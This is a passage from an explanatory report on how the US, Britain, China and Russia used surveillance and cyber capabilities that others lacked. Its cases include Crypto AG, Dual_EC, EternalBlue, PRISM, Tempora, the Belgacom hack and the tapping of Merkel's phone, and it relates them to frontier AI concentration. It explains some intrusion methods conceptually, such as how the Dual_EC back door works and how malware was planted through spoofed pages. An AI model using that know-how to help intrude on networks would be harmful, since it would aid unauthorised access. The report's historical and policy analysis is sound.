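# How great powers have used surveillance and cyber capabilities that others lacked

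## What counts as an exclusive capability and an outside check

States have long spied on one another's messages, but over the past half-century, and especially since most communications moved onto the internet, a handful of governments have learned to do it on a scale that others cannot match. They can read the messages of foreign governments, companies and private people, enter foreign computer networks and stay there for years, and in some cases damage the equipment that those networks control. The public record of such conduct is fullest for the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Most of the countries they targeted could not do the same in return, and many did not know for years that they had been targeted.

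That record bears on what states do with a power that others lack when nobody outside can stop them. This matters more now because frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, may end up in the hands of a few states. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 15% for China and 5% for the European Union, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Some people want to base policy on that concentration. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among its members and restrict access for adversaries. Ryan (2026) criticises this plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* for leaving out most of the world. Taken to its extreme, such a coalition would be an AI club, a small group of states that alone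 may develop or use frontier AI. Governments have also begun to ration access. In June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from two of its models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within a fortnight, it had let Anthropic supply some "trusted" US firms, the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

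### Exclusive capability

An exclusive capability is a means of watching or disrupting others that only a few states have and that its targets cannot match or reliably detect. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, has long used a narrower standard called "Nobody But Us", or NOBUS. Buchanan's 2017 essay *Nobody But Us* explains the problem NOBUS was meant to solve. Americans and their adversaries now use the same operating systems, phones and internet routers, so a weakness that the NSA leaves open to spy on others also exposes Americans to spying. Under NOBUS, the agency is supposed to close every weakness except those so complex, difficult or inaccessible that only the United States can use them. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption flaw that takes "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit. Hardly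 anyone else has that much computing power, so in Hayden's view the agency has no legal or ethical duty to get the flaw fixed.

A capability can be exclusive without being secret. Buchanan notes that an adversary may know an American capability exists and still be unable to copy it or do much about it. More than one state can also hold an exclusive capability, because exclusivity depends on the target. A technique that China or Russia could match and might detect can be beyond the abilities of a small country with no cyber service of its own.

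Exclusivity among the great powers was always partial, as the case of Juniper shows. Juniper was an equipment maker whose customers included NATO and the US government. In 2008 somebody altered its code so that its encryption became vulnerable to a back door, a hidden weakness that lets those who know of it decrypt the traffic. The NSA had placed that back door in a widely approved encryption component, and Buchanan thinks the agency was probably behind the change at Juniper too, though the company denies having acted at the NSA's direction. Four years later another unknown party, quite likely a foreign intelligence service, swapped in its own numerical constants so that it could use the back door.

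Theft did similar damage. The NSA secretly used ETERNALBLUE, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows and let an intruder spread quickly through a network, for a reported five years. A group that called itself the Shadow Brokers obtained NSA material and published the tool. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but about a month after the tool was published, hackers adapted it and infected hundreds of thousands of computers without the fix, forcing shutdowns across Britain's National Health Service.

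Rivals have also built capabilities. WaterISAC's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), a digest for American water utilities, reports that US agencies rank China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to the country's critical infrastructure and consider Russia a persistent and advanced one. This complicates any lesson for an AI club, because a great power that held back may have done so because a rival could respond in kind, and a group with a real monopoly would not have that reason.

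### Outside checks, internal oversight and deterrence

An outside check is a body that the acting government does not control and that can both see what the government does and stop or penalise it. It could be a foreign court, a treaty inspector or the affected state itself. An affected state has very little ability to do either if its foreign minister learns from a newspaper that another state has tapped the ministry's phones, and can respond only by summoning the ambassador.

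Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for an outside check. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites in countries that distrust one another, under a system that, in Ryan's words, was "designed for rivals as well as friends". No comparable inspectorate exists for espionage or cyber operations. It also matters which states a check serves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of a draft treaty to hold back superintelligent AI gives the power to verify compliance to a council that would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. The two could then check each other, but states without a seat would have no check on either.

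Internal oversight is supervision by a state's own courts, committees and inspectors. The American system is the most elaborate of the four, and the NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* describes it as scrutiny "both from the outside and from within". The outside bodies it lists are the intelligence committees of the House and the Senate, the President's Intelligence Oversight Board, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and the Departments of Defense and Justice. These bodies are outside the NSA, but all are part of the American state, and their task is to hold the agency to American law. The privacy protection set out in the overview covers "U.S. persons" wherever they are, meaning citizens, permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, and associations with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents. It does not cover a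 Brazilian in Brazil, for example.

Internal oversight still has some value, since an independent domestic judge may be stricter with an intelligence agency than a timid foreign government would be. But the judge applies the law of the state that does the spying, and the people that state spies on abroad had no say in that law and can rarely bring a case under it.

Deterrence differs from an outside check in that a government holds back because it expects a rival to retaliate, without anyone having to discover or stop a particular operation. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that attackers can never be sure of staying hidden, and that deterrence in cyberspace is possible only because of this risk. A targeted state acts as an outside check when it finds an intruder, expels it and imposes sanctions, and as a deterrent when the prospect of its response keeps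 intruders away. Both require some strength, which the targets of an exclusive capability tend to lack.

### Four kinds of conduct

Great powers have collected information, gained access to networks in advance of possible attacks (prepositioning), carried out disruptive attacks, and supplied surveillance tools to other governments. The distinctions matter because states treat these acts very differently, and tolerate collecting information far more readily than disruptive attacks.

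Most of the collection discussed here is signals intelligence, which is drawn from intercepted communications and data. The NSA's definition also includes signals from radars and weapons systems. Through its PRISM programme, for example, the NSA used legal demands to obtain the emails, messages and images of foreign intelligence targets from American companies such as Microsoft and Google. Agencies can also collect metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, which often remains visible even when encryption hides what people say.

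When a state cannot get data from a cable or a company, it can break into the device itself. It usually does this with malware, software that does things the computer's owner has not authorised, such as recording keystrokes or copying files. The intruder may trick a user into opening the malware or exploit a flaw in the machine's software. The most valuable flaws are zero-day vulnerabilities, which are unknown to those who could fix them, so even a computer with every update installed is exposed. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, extends the term to flaws in hardware and firmware. A government that finds a zero-day has to choose between exploiting it and reporting it to the manufacturer. The flaw that ETERNALBLUE exploited was kept secret for five years.

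Intruders who steal a valid password can work without malware by using the tools already installed on the network, a method that specialists call living off the land. It leaves little for antivirus software to find.

Prepositioning means gaining and keeping access to a network so that one can disrupt it later. The standard example is Volt Typhoon, the Western name for a hacking group that the United States and its allies tie to the Chinese state, though Beijing denies the connection. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, reported that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies worried that the group could move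 from there to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as substations and water pumps. An intruder who reaches those computers may be able to cut off a utility's supply, whereas one in its office network can read its email.

Prepositioning, or gaining access to a network to disrupt it later, looks the same as spying at first. The intruder uses the same password and gets the same access, and only what they do or don't do next distinguishes the two. The agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's intent from its choice of targets and its pattern of behaviour, neither of which fitted ordinary espionage. A target with fewer investigators might never get far enough to make that inference.

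A disruptive attack stops, damages or destroys a system rather than copying its data. Stuxnet did this to Iran's nuclear programme. Buchanan, who treats it as an American operation, writes that its code contained at least five zero-days, more than any earlier operation had used. Investigators usually name the United States and Israel as the states responsible, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

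In the fourth kind of conduct, a state or companies under its influence sell or give surveillance tools to another government, which uses them on its own population. Chinese companies, for instance, built the camera network that Ecuador's police and emergency services use. The supplier may never see the recordings. This conduct belongs with the other three because it spreads a capability to governments that could not have built it, and because the people being watched have even less say over the supplier than over their own rulers.

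### Attribution and how sure anyone is

Attribution is a judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who carried out an operation. Lin distinguishes three things it can identify: the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. Technical evidence helps most in identifying the machine. Identifying the responsible party also raises legal and political questions, since the hacker may be a soldier, a contractor or a criminal whom a government chooses to leave alone.

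The US Intelligence Community's *Background to Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017) describes how American agencies attribute cyber operations. Analysts compare the traces of an operation with earlier operations and with the tools and habits of known groups. They then judge whether the incident was isolated, who probably did it and why, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it. Words such as "likely" express how probable the analysts think something is. A separate rating of low, moderate or high confidence reflects how well evidence, reasoning and precedents support the judgement, so an agency can call something likely with only low confidence.

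Sophos' *Confidence assessment*, which adapts the American scale for the security company's own use, warns that even high-confidence judgements may be wrong. Agencies can also read the same material differently. In the 2017 assessment, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia's president had wanted to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the NSA had only moderate confidence, and the finding has remained in dispute. The governments and companies that publish attributions do not have to use a common scale. They also seldom publish the full evidence, because that would reveal how they obtained it, so outsiders usually have to decide how far to trust the accuser.

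### The services, and what to ask of each case

Six organisations recur:

- The NSA is the signals intelligence agency of the United States and comes under the Department of Defense.
- Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is its British counterpart and its close partner in the Five Eyes, the signals intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
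- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence service, which spies abroad and hunts spies at home.
- The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has signals intelligence and cyber units of its own.
- The GRU is the intelligence directorate of the Russian General Staff.
- The FSB, Russia's domestic security service and the main heir of the Soviet KGB, also breaks into networks abroad.

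The questions for each case are whom the state targeted and why, who could have stopped it, and what did stop it. The last two often have different answers. The NSA could have ended the danger from ETERNALBLUE at any time by telling Microsoft about the flaw, but it lost exclusive control of the tool through a theft. A domestic court may have the authority to halt a programme that actually ends because its targets start to encrypt their messages. Some operations have no documented end.

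All the answers come from operations that became known, and the four states' operations became known in different ways. Much of the public evidence on American and British collection comes from the two countries' own documents, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. Most of the evidence on China and Russia comes from the governments and companies that accuse them. If the record shows a difference between two states, they may have acted differently, or the difference may only reflect who disclosed their operations.

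## How a few states gained access that others lacked

To read foreign messages, a government has to get copies of them and break any encryption. The United States and Britain could get copies more easily than any other country because so many of the world's cables and internet companies were within their reach. To read encrypted messages, American agencies joined West Germany in secretly buying a maker of cipher machines and, by most accounts, got a weakness written into a public encryption standard. They also kept a stock of software flaws for breaking into computers.

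### Cables and platforms

About 97% of internet traffic between continents travels through roughly 300 undersea cables, according to Farrell and Newman (2019). The cables come ashore at fixed landing stations, and networks on land exchange traffic at a limited number of points. An agency that can copy data at these places can collect messages between people who live far away.

The NSA collects foreign targets' communications through a programme known as Upstream. It chooses identifiers that the targets use, such as email addresses, and American telecommunications companies have to help it pick out the matching traffic as it crosses their lines. AT&T is especially useful because it has close ties with other phone and internet providers. According to Farrell and Newman, the NSA uses AT&T's infrastructure to tap communications that other companies process.

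PRISM operates under the same law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The agency sends the identifier to the company that holds the account, and the company must hand over the messages. This avoids a problem with cable taps, which may pick up only encrypted traffic. According to slides that Snowden leaked, Microsoft was the first company to take part, in 2007, and Apple joined in 2012. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers. In 2011 a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote that the agency was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, and that only about 9% of them came from Upstream.

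The NSA asked companies for some data, but it also tapped, without Google's knowledge, the links the company used to reconcile data held in different countries. Hayden, the former NSA director, defended using the American technology industry, calling it "a home game for us".

Britain's advantage was its location, since many of the cables between Europe and North America come ashore there. Before the First World War, it had a near monopoly over the communications infrastructure of international trade and planned to use it against its enemies' economies.

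In June 2013 the Guardian reported, based on Snowden's documents, that GCHQ was running a programme called Tempora. Unlike Upstream, which filters traffic as it passes, Tempora stored most of it first. GCHQ threw out bulky material such as file-sharing downloads, kept the content of the rest for three days and the metadata for 30, and let analysts search the store. GCHQ had taps on more than 200 cables and could process data from at least 46 of them at once. By 2012 about 300 GCHQ analysts and 250 from the NSA were working through the results. GCHQ would not confirm the programme, but said all its work followed a strict legal framework.

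### Power over the hubs of a network

Farrell and Newman call the wider pattern "weaponized interdependence". They observe that networks tend to become lopsided as they grow, because new users join the service that most others already use and operators save money by sending traffic through a few large hubs. Users then find it hard to leave, since a rival service is of little use until many others move as well. Businesses created these hubs for their own reasons, but a state with physical or legal control over one can use it in two ways.

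Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a state with control over a hub in a global network can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could observe every inmate. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use also requires laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator obey. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more loosely, as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

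One clear case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena the data. SWIFT kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia, which made a subpoena hard to resist, and it secretly gave the Treasury data for years. When the arrangement became public, European politicians protested, but the EU let it continue in return for a share of the intelligence.

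SWIFT also served as a chokepoint. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, banned it from serving targeted Iranian banks, which locked them out of the international payment system. Farrell and Newman thought that Washington might have struggled to impose this ban if Europe had opposed it. In 2018, however, SWIFT cut off key Iranian institutions when the United States abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, even though the EU had not. SWIFT said it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

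The United States watched others on the internet but rarely shut them out of it. It had few legal means to make online companies exclude others, and successive administrations believed an open internet served American interests. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic bar foreigners from two of its models suggests this restraint does not extend to frontier AI.

The theory also has a limit, because a state that exploits its hubs gives others a reason to leave them. Western threats to cut Russia off from SWIFT in 2014 led Vladimir Putin to warn that more countries were setting up alternative payment systems. Farrell and Newman offer their two cases only as a test of plausibility. Both mainly concern American power, so they are weaker evidence about how China or Russia would use a hub.

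### The Five Eyes as a club

Even the United States does not control every useful hub, and the Five Eyes arrangement lets its members use one another's hubs. It grew out of wartime codebreaking. In March 1946 British and American officials signed what became known as the UKUSA agreement, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade. Britain and the United States kept the text secret until 2010.

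Besides finished reports, the agreement covers intercepted traffic, captured code documents and equipment, analysis of who is communicating with whom, codebreaking, translation, and information about how foreign communications systems work. One side can withhold something only if the other agrees. NSA analysts searched Tempora's store of data from British cables under this partnership. The Guardian reported in 2013 that the NSA had also paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years.

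The 1946 UKUSA agreement applied to "foreign" communications, a term that excluded those of the United States and the British Empire. This led to an understanding that members would not target one another, but it is a custom that no outside body enforces. A draft NSA directive from 2005, leaked by Snowden, allowed the agency to target people and systems in the other four member countries without their governments' consent if American interests required it.

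States outside the five have less protection from the group's spying. The NSA calls its partners among these states third parties, and there were about 30, including Germany and several other NATO members. They give the agency intelligence and receive some in return, and a few, including Denmark, have helped it reach cables on their territory. But according to an NSA document that Der Spiegel published in 2013, the agency "can, and often do[es], target the signals" of most of these partners.

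### Control of a supplier: Crypto AG

West Germany wanted to join the Five Eyes but never got in. From 1970, though, its foreign intelligence service, the BND, was an equal partner in one of the most productive American operations of the Cold War. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post, describes the operation based on internal CIA and BND histories.

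Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made machines that many governments used to encrypt their diplomatic and military messages. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had become rich by supplying the US Army during the Second World War. In 1951 he reached a secret understanding with his friend William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and the US government would compensate him for the lost sales. At this stage, other countries got weaker machines, but nobody had tampered with them.

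When Crypto moved to electronic circuits, it lacked the expertise to design them. Electronic cipher machines produce a long stream of seemingly random characters and combine it with the message. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produces the same stream and removes it. The method is safe as long as nobody else can predict the stream. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a clever designer could make a circuit whose output seemed never to repeat but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto released the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The agency still had to intercept each message, but rigging the machines sometimes cut the time needed to decode one from months to seconds.

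In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy Crypto for about $5.75 million, in equal shares. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies, and only one member of the board knew who they were. Crypto made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest. More than 120 countries used its equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, though the files name only 62 customers, and some of those may have had secure models.

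The Soviet Union and China distrusted Crypto AG's Western ties and never bought from it. Its customers included Iran, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, which generally had less chance of discovering the weakness in its machines. At times in the 1980s, those machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The agency could read 80 to 90% of Iran's messages. It monitored Egypt's communications during the Camp David peace talks in 1978, and in 1982 the United States passed intelligence about Argentina's forces to Britain during the Falklands War.

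The Americans also spied on their allies Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all members of NATO by the end of the Cold War, and wanted to sell rigged machines to almost any government they could deceive. This shocked the Germans. Wolbert Smidt, a former head of the BND, complained that the United States treated its allies like countries of the Third World.

Employees and customers came close to discovering the secret several times. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic, and Crypto's chief executive fired the engineer who had apparently repaired the Syrian machines. When Argentina grew suspicious after the Falklands War, the company sent its scientific adviser, a mathematician working for the two agencies, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. The agencies wanted weaknesses that would pass the usual statistical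 tests and look like human error if anyone found them.

Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months. He knew nothing of the rigging, but his public account of his detention set off press investigations. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran soon resumed buying. The BND, which feared political damage in Europe if the truth came out, sold its share to the CIA for $17 million in 1993. The CIA continued the operation until 2018, by which time strong encryption had become cheap and common and the company was worth little.

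Switzerland could have acted as an outside check, since Crypto operated on its soil. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees the country's intelligence services, found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service knew from autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The service instead set out to learn how to break the machines itself, and later did so with American consent. It told neither the defence minister nor the federal police, who investigated Crypto's ownership in 1994 and 1995 and gave up without an answer.

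The delegation concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did. It also found the cooperation legal, because Swiss law let the service and a foreign agency jointly use a Swiss company to spy on other countries. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation of the delegation's summary with commentary, only the successive heads of the service and at most two other employees knew the secret while the service was a separate agency. Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France, members of the Maximator codebreaking alliance, also exchanged details of the weakened algorithms. The states that knew the secret were using it and had little reason to reveal it.

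People on the operation's own side wrote both internal histories and had reason to celebrate it. They largely avoid the question of what Washington knew about killings and other abuses by governments whose messages it was reading. The Post's source allowed it to publish only excerpts. The Swiss delegation obtained the CIA history separately and had no doubt that it was authentic, although the delegation found mistakes in the passages about Switzerland.

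### A weakened standard: Dual_EC

Owning a manufacturer gave the NSA access to that manufacturer's customers, while a weakness in a public standard could affect every company that followed it. The Juniper back door relied on such a standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NSA staff had helped to write and NIST approved in 2006.

Encryption software needs random numbers to create keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC keeps a secret internal number, *s*, and uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, which are printed in the standard. In each round it multiplies *P* by *s* to get a new secret number, then multiplies *Q* by that number to produce its output. Multiplying a point is easy, but working out the multiplier from the result is practically impossible.

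Whoever chose the points may know a number *d* such that *P* = *d* × *Q*. Anyone who knows *d* can multiply it by one block of output, which is the new secret number times *Q*. The result is the new secret number times *P*, which gives the generator's next internal number and makes all its later output predictable. The generator drops 16 bits from each block, but an ordinary computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

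Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had *d*, because the points look the same either way. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that, according to documents from Snowden, the NSA had worked to get a weakness into the standard. NIST advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

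The design appears to fit the NOBUS idea well, since only the holder of *d* could use the back door. But this protection depended on the two points staying unchanged. The intruder who replaced the constants at Juniper could use their own *Q* without knowing the NSA's secret.

### Hoarded flaws and the loss of EternalBlue

Zero-day vulnerabilities let an agency read messages before the sender encrypts them or after the recipient decrypts them. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 of these flaws in 2017 and estimated that they stayed secret for almost seven years on average, and that outsiders would find about 6% of a given stock within a year. Researchers with other data have put that rate higher. An agency can therefore expect to keep most of its flaws to itself for several years, unless someone steals them. The US government has a formal process for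 deciding which ones to disclose.

EternalBlue stayed secret for about five years. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers, a group whose identity has not been publicly established, first offered stolen NSA tools for sale. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it knew of the theft, and Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April.

On 12 May, four weeks later, the WannaCry worm began to spread. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached, demanded payment to restore them, and used EternalBlue to reach other machines without anyone clicking on anything. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A British security researcher stopped most of the spread that day by registering a web address that the worm checked before running.

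In England the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and forced them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The government later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. In June the NotPetya attack, which the two governments attributed to Russia, also used EternalBlue.

Outsiders had probably obtained some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group widely linked to China had been using variants of NSA tools since March 2016. Its researchers thought the group had most likely observed an American attack and rebuilt the tools from network traffic it had captured.

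## Spying on allied leaders, companies and international bodies

The NSA could reach far more people than its analysts could follow, so it had to choose its targets. It did so largely on behalf of other parts of the US government, which it calls its customers, and it followed leaders of close allies for them. GCHQ broke into a telephone company in Belgium, which was Britain's partner in both NATO and the European Union.

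### From a priority to a phone number

The United States has ranked its intelligence priorities in a table called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework since President George W. Bush ordered the system in February 2003. The NSA's staff note *NIPF* (2003) explains that the table links each intelligence issue to particular countries or organisations. Der Spiegel's *Embassy Espionage* (2013), an account of spying on the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, describes a version in which 1 marked the highest interest and 5 the lowest. The intentions of China's leaders rated a 1, and those of Brazil's and Mexico's leaders a 3. Germany's economic stability and foreign policy aims each rated a 3, but the field for its leaders' intentions was empty.

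Officials turn a priority into an entry on a second list, the National SIGINT Requirements List. Analysts then need a selector, the NSA's term for something a machine can look for, such as a phone number. Staff "task" a selector when they enter it so that collection can begin. Der Spiegel saw what appeared to be the NSA's record for Merkel. It listed the number of the mobile phone she used to talk to ministers and party colleagues, named the subscriber as "GE Chancellor Merkel" and marked the entry as active. The agency's European States Branch had asked for the intelligence, and the Special Collection Service, a joint NSA and CIA unit that works under cover in American embassies, was responsible for collecting it.

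In October 2006, staff of the NSA's Signals Intelligence Directorate (SID) circulated a memo, *Customers Can Help SID Obtain Targetable Phone Numbers* (2006), reporting that a US official had recently given the agency 200 phone numbers belonging to 35 world leaders. Most were probably public already, but 43 were new to the analysts, who targeted them for interception along with several others. The new numbers had so far produced "little reportable intelligence", apparently because the leaders did not use them for sensitive conversations. But they had led analysts to other numbers, which the agency also targeted. The staff considered this a success and asked colleagues to find more officials willing to share their contacts. The agency's customers included the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Eavesdropped on 35 World Leaders*.

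The memo does not name the 35 leaders or indicate that anyone considered whether their governments were friendly or what would happen if a leader found out. An official's address book was apparently enough to start the process, although the memo was only a short notice to staff and someone may have considered these questions elsewhere.

The NSA also used a system called Nymrod to gather what it already had on a leader, by searching secret reports and transcripts of intercepted calls, faxes and computer traffic for names. The Intercept reported that a 2009 document refers to a list of 122 heads of state and government. The document offers more than 300 citations for Merkel. The page that became public shows only about a dozen names, including Syria's Bashar al-Assad and Belarus's Alexander Lukashenko. A citation may come from other people's conversations about Merkel, so the figure does not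 show how many of her own calls the agency intercepted.

American judges approved surveillance of allies as well as rivals. In March 2013 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorised the NSA to intercept communications related to Germany. According to The Intercept, it had given similar permission for China, Russia, Japan, Mexico and Brazil.

### The chancellor's phone

In October 2013, Der Spiegel showed the German government its evidence that the United States had spied on Angela Merkel. Her foreign policy adviser asked Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, whether it was true. The Germans understood from Rice's first answer that the United States would deny it. A few days later she ruled out only present and future surveillance, which the Germans took as confirmation. Merkel then phoned Obama. According to her office, he apologised and said that he had not known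 about the surveillance and would have stopped it if he had.

The German broadcaster DW relayed a report in the newspaper Bild am Sonntag that the NSA had sent its findings on Merkel directly to the White House. This could be true even if the president did not know the findings came from her phone, since an intelligence report can reach a president's staff without the president learning its source.

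The NSA's record on Merkel was dated 2002, when she led the opposition, and Der Spiegel concluded that the agency had followed her for more than a decade. Two other German news organisations showed the record to NSA insiders, who thought the target was whoever held the office of chancellor, according to Electrospaces' *New interpretations of NSA monitoring the German chancellor* (2014). In 2002 that was Gerhard Schröder, whose opposition to invading Iraq made Washington fear a split in NATO. The NSA would then have put Merkel's name into the entry after she took office in 2005. This reading explains why the record lists her as chancellor and gives an understandable reason for starting the surveillance. On this reading, the NSA also kept up the surveillance for years after the dispute with Schröder had ended.

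The Special Collection Service probably listened from the American embassy, close to the chancellery. Der Spiegel reported that the unit worked from about 80 places around the world, 19 of them in Europe. Eavesdropping from an embassy is illegal in nearly every country, but diplomatic status protects the staff. The unit's guidelines warned that discovery of its equipment "would cause serious harm to relations" with the host government.

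WikiLeaks, a group that publishes secret documents, released 145 phone numbers of senior German officials that the NSA had targeted in *NSA Helped CIA Outmanoeuvre Europe on Torture* (2015). It also released several of the agency's reports, which give some idea of what the NSA learned in Germany. One, from October 2011, described Merkel's views on the Greek debt crisis and her disagreements with her finance minister. Another concerned Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the foreign minister, who visited Washington in November 2005 amid reports that the CIA was flying prisoners through Germany to secret prisons. The analysts wrote that Steinmeier "seemed relieved" to have had no definitive answer about the flights. This gave Washington useful evidence that Berlin would not press the matter.

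### Belgacom: hacking a company to reach its customers

GCHQ hacked Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications provider, to get at the messages it carried for others. Belgacom's customers included the European Commission, the European Parliament and the European Council. The Intercept and two newspapers reconstructed the operation from GCHQ documents and interviews with people familiar with the company's investigation.

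A Belgacom subsidiary ran one of the world's largest roaming hubs, which connect travellers' phones abroad. GCHQ could use the hub to spy on its targets' phones as they moved around Europe. The agency also hoped to reach the subsidiary's links with phone companies in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and to collect messages before the network encrypted them.

GCHQ targeted the engineers who maintained Belgacom's network, because they had the widest access to it. Its analysts searched internet traffic they had already intercepted for computers that seemed to belong to the company's staff. They confirmed the users' identities with cookies, the small files that sites such as Google and LinkedIn place on visitors' computers. GCHQ documents name three engineers as targets. The agency redirected their browsers to a fake LinkedIn page, which infected their computers with malware.

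The Intercept reports that GCHQ first gained access to Belgacom's network in 2010. In a review of early 2011, GCHQ recorded that it had got "both deep into the network and at the edge of the network". By December 2011 it had also broken into links that carried mobile data between Belgacom and other operators, including encrypted links.

In the summer of 2012 Belgacom employees complained of trouble receiving emails. The company's technicians could not find the cause and left the problem unresolved. It came back, worse, after a Windows update in June 2013, and Microsoft could not explain it either. The company called in Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, which found malware disguised as Microsoft software. The malware had infected more than 120 systems, including the large routers at the centre of the international network. Sources close to the investigation thought it would probably have stayed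 there for several more years if the email server had not failed.

At the end of August somebody deleted part of the malware remotely, apparently because GCHQ had realised that Belgacom had found it. The company tried to remove the rest in September, and Der Spiegel then published documents from Snowden that identified GCHQ as the intruder.

Belgacom maintained that the intruders had not compromised its customers' communications, but GCHQ's documents show that it could collect private data passing through the network. Nobody independent examined the routers, because the company let only their manufacturer, Cisco, handle them. Some of those involved believe parts of the malware remained. GCHQ declined to comment on the case, saying only that its work was legal, necessary and proportionate. Belgian prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry.

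The attribution to GCHQ is unusually firm because the agency described the hack in its own files, and codenames from those files also appear in the malware, which researchers call Regin. The Intercept found the same malware on European Union computers that the NSA had targeted. The published files do not show whose messages GCHQ read, so the public cannot tell how much it learned about the EU institutions.

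GCHQ did something similar to three German companies. It hacked the servers of Stellar and Cetel, which provide satellite communications, and targeted IABG, a contractor with close ties to the German government. Its target lists included engineers and Stellar's chief executive. GCHQ was probably most interested in the companies' customers. Cetel, for example, connected governments in Africa and the Middle East to the internet.

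### Denmark's cables

Some partner services gave the NSA access, so it did not always have to break in. Denmark's foreign intelligence service, FE, let it run a search system called XKeyscore on internet and phone traffic at a site near Copenhagen. Between 2012 and 2014, according to The Record's *NSA spied on European politicians through Danish telecommunications hub*, the NSA entered the phone numbers and email addresses of politicians from Germany, France, Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands and collected their calls, texts, emails and chats. DW's *Danish secret service helped US spy on Merkel* (2021) names Merkel, Steinmeier and Peer Steinbrück, the Social Democrats' candidate for chancellor, among the targets.

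The evidence comes from the Dunhammer report, a secret Danish investigation whose findings reached the Danish broadcaster DR and its European partners. Neither the NSA nor FE commented. Denmark's defence ministry said only that systematic eavesdropping on close allies was unacceptable.

The NSA also spied on Denmark's own foreign and finance ministries and on a Danish weapons manufacturer, and DW reported that FE had helped with this too. Danish officials stopped the operation in 2014 after learning that the NSA had spied on members of their government. In 2020 Denmark suspended several senior FE officials, but a commission of inquiry later found no grounds for criticising the service.

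Thomas Wegener Friis, a Danish expert on intelligence, thinks FE had to choose whom to work with and chose the Americans over its European partners. Germany's service may have made a similar choice. Statewatch's *Spying Close to Home* summarises a Der Spiegel report that the service seems to have known the United States was spying on European targets from a secretive base and did nothing to stop it. As in the Crypto affair, a state that could see the spying also took part in it. But the Danish cables came ashore in Denmark, so when its government objected, it could end the access without Washington's consent.

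### International bodies, aid groups and Petrobras

Other leaked documents name a wide range of targets without always revealing what the agencies obtained:

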